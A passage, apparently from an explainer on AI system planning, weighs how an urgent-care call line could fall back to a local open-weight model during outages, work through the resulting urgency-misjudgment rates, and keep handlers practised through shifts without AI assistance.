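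A second closed provider could take over in seconds if the line already used it for some calls. But a storm that brings in hundreds of calls may also cut the internet connection the line needs to reach either provider. An open-weight model on computers in the building, with its own emergency power, could keep running. The line therefore has a much better reason to pay for local computers than the benefits service does.

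The danger is that the local model could misjudge urgency. Suppose a fifth of the calls, or 90 an hour, are urgent, and the main model underestimates the urgency of 1% of them while the local model underestimates 3%. Switching to the local model would add nearly two such errors an hour, and tired handlers might not correct every one. The line could limit the local model to writing notes and use the fixed questions to assess urgency. If that brought the average call down to six and a half minutes, about 49 of the 60 regular handlers would be busy.

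The fixed questions are also the best protection if the main model starts to underestimate certain symptoms, since another model might make the same mistake. But handlers who have relied on AI suggestions for a year may be slow or uncertain without them. The line could have each handler work one shift a month with the model switched off, and supervisors could use those shifts to check how long calls take without it.
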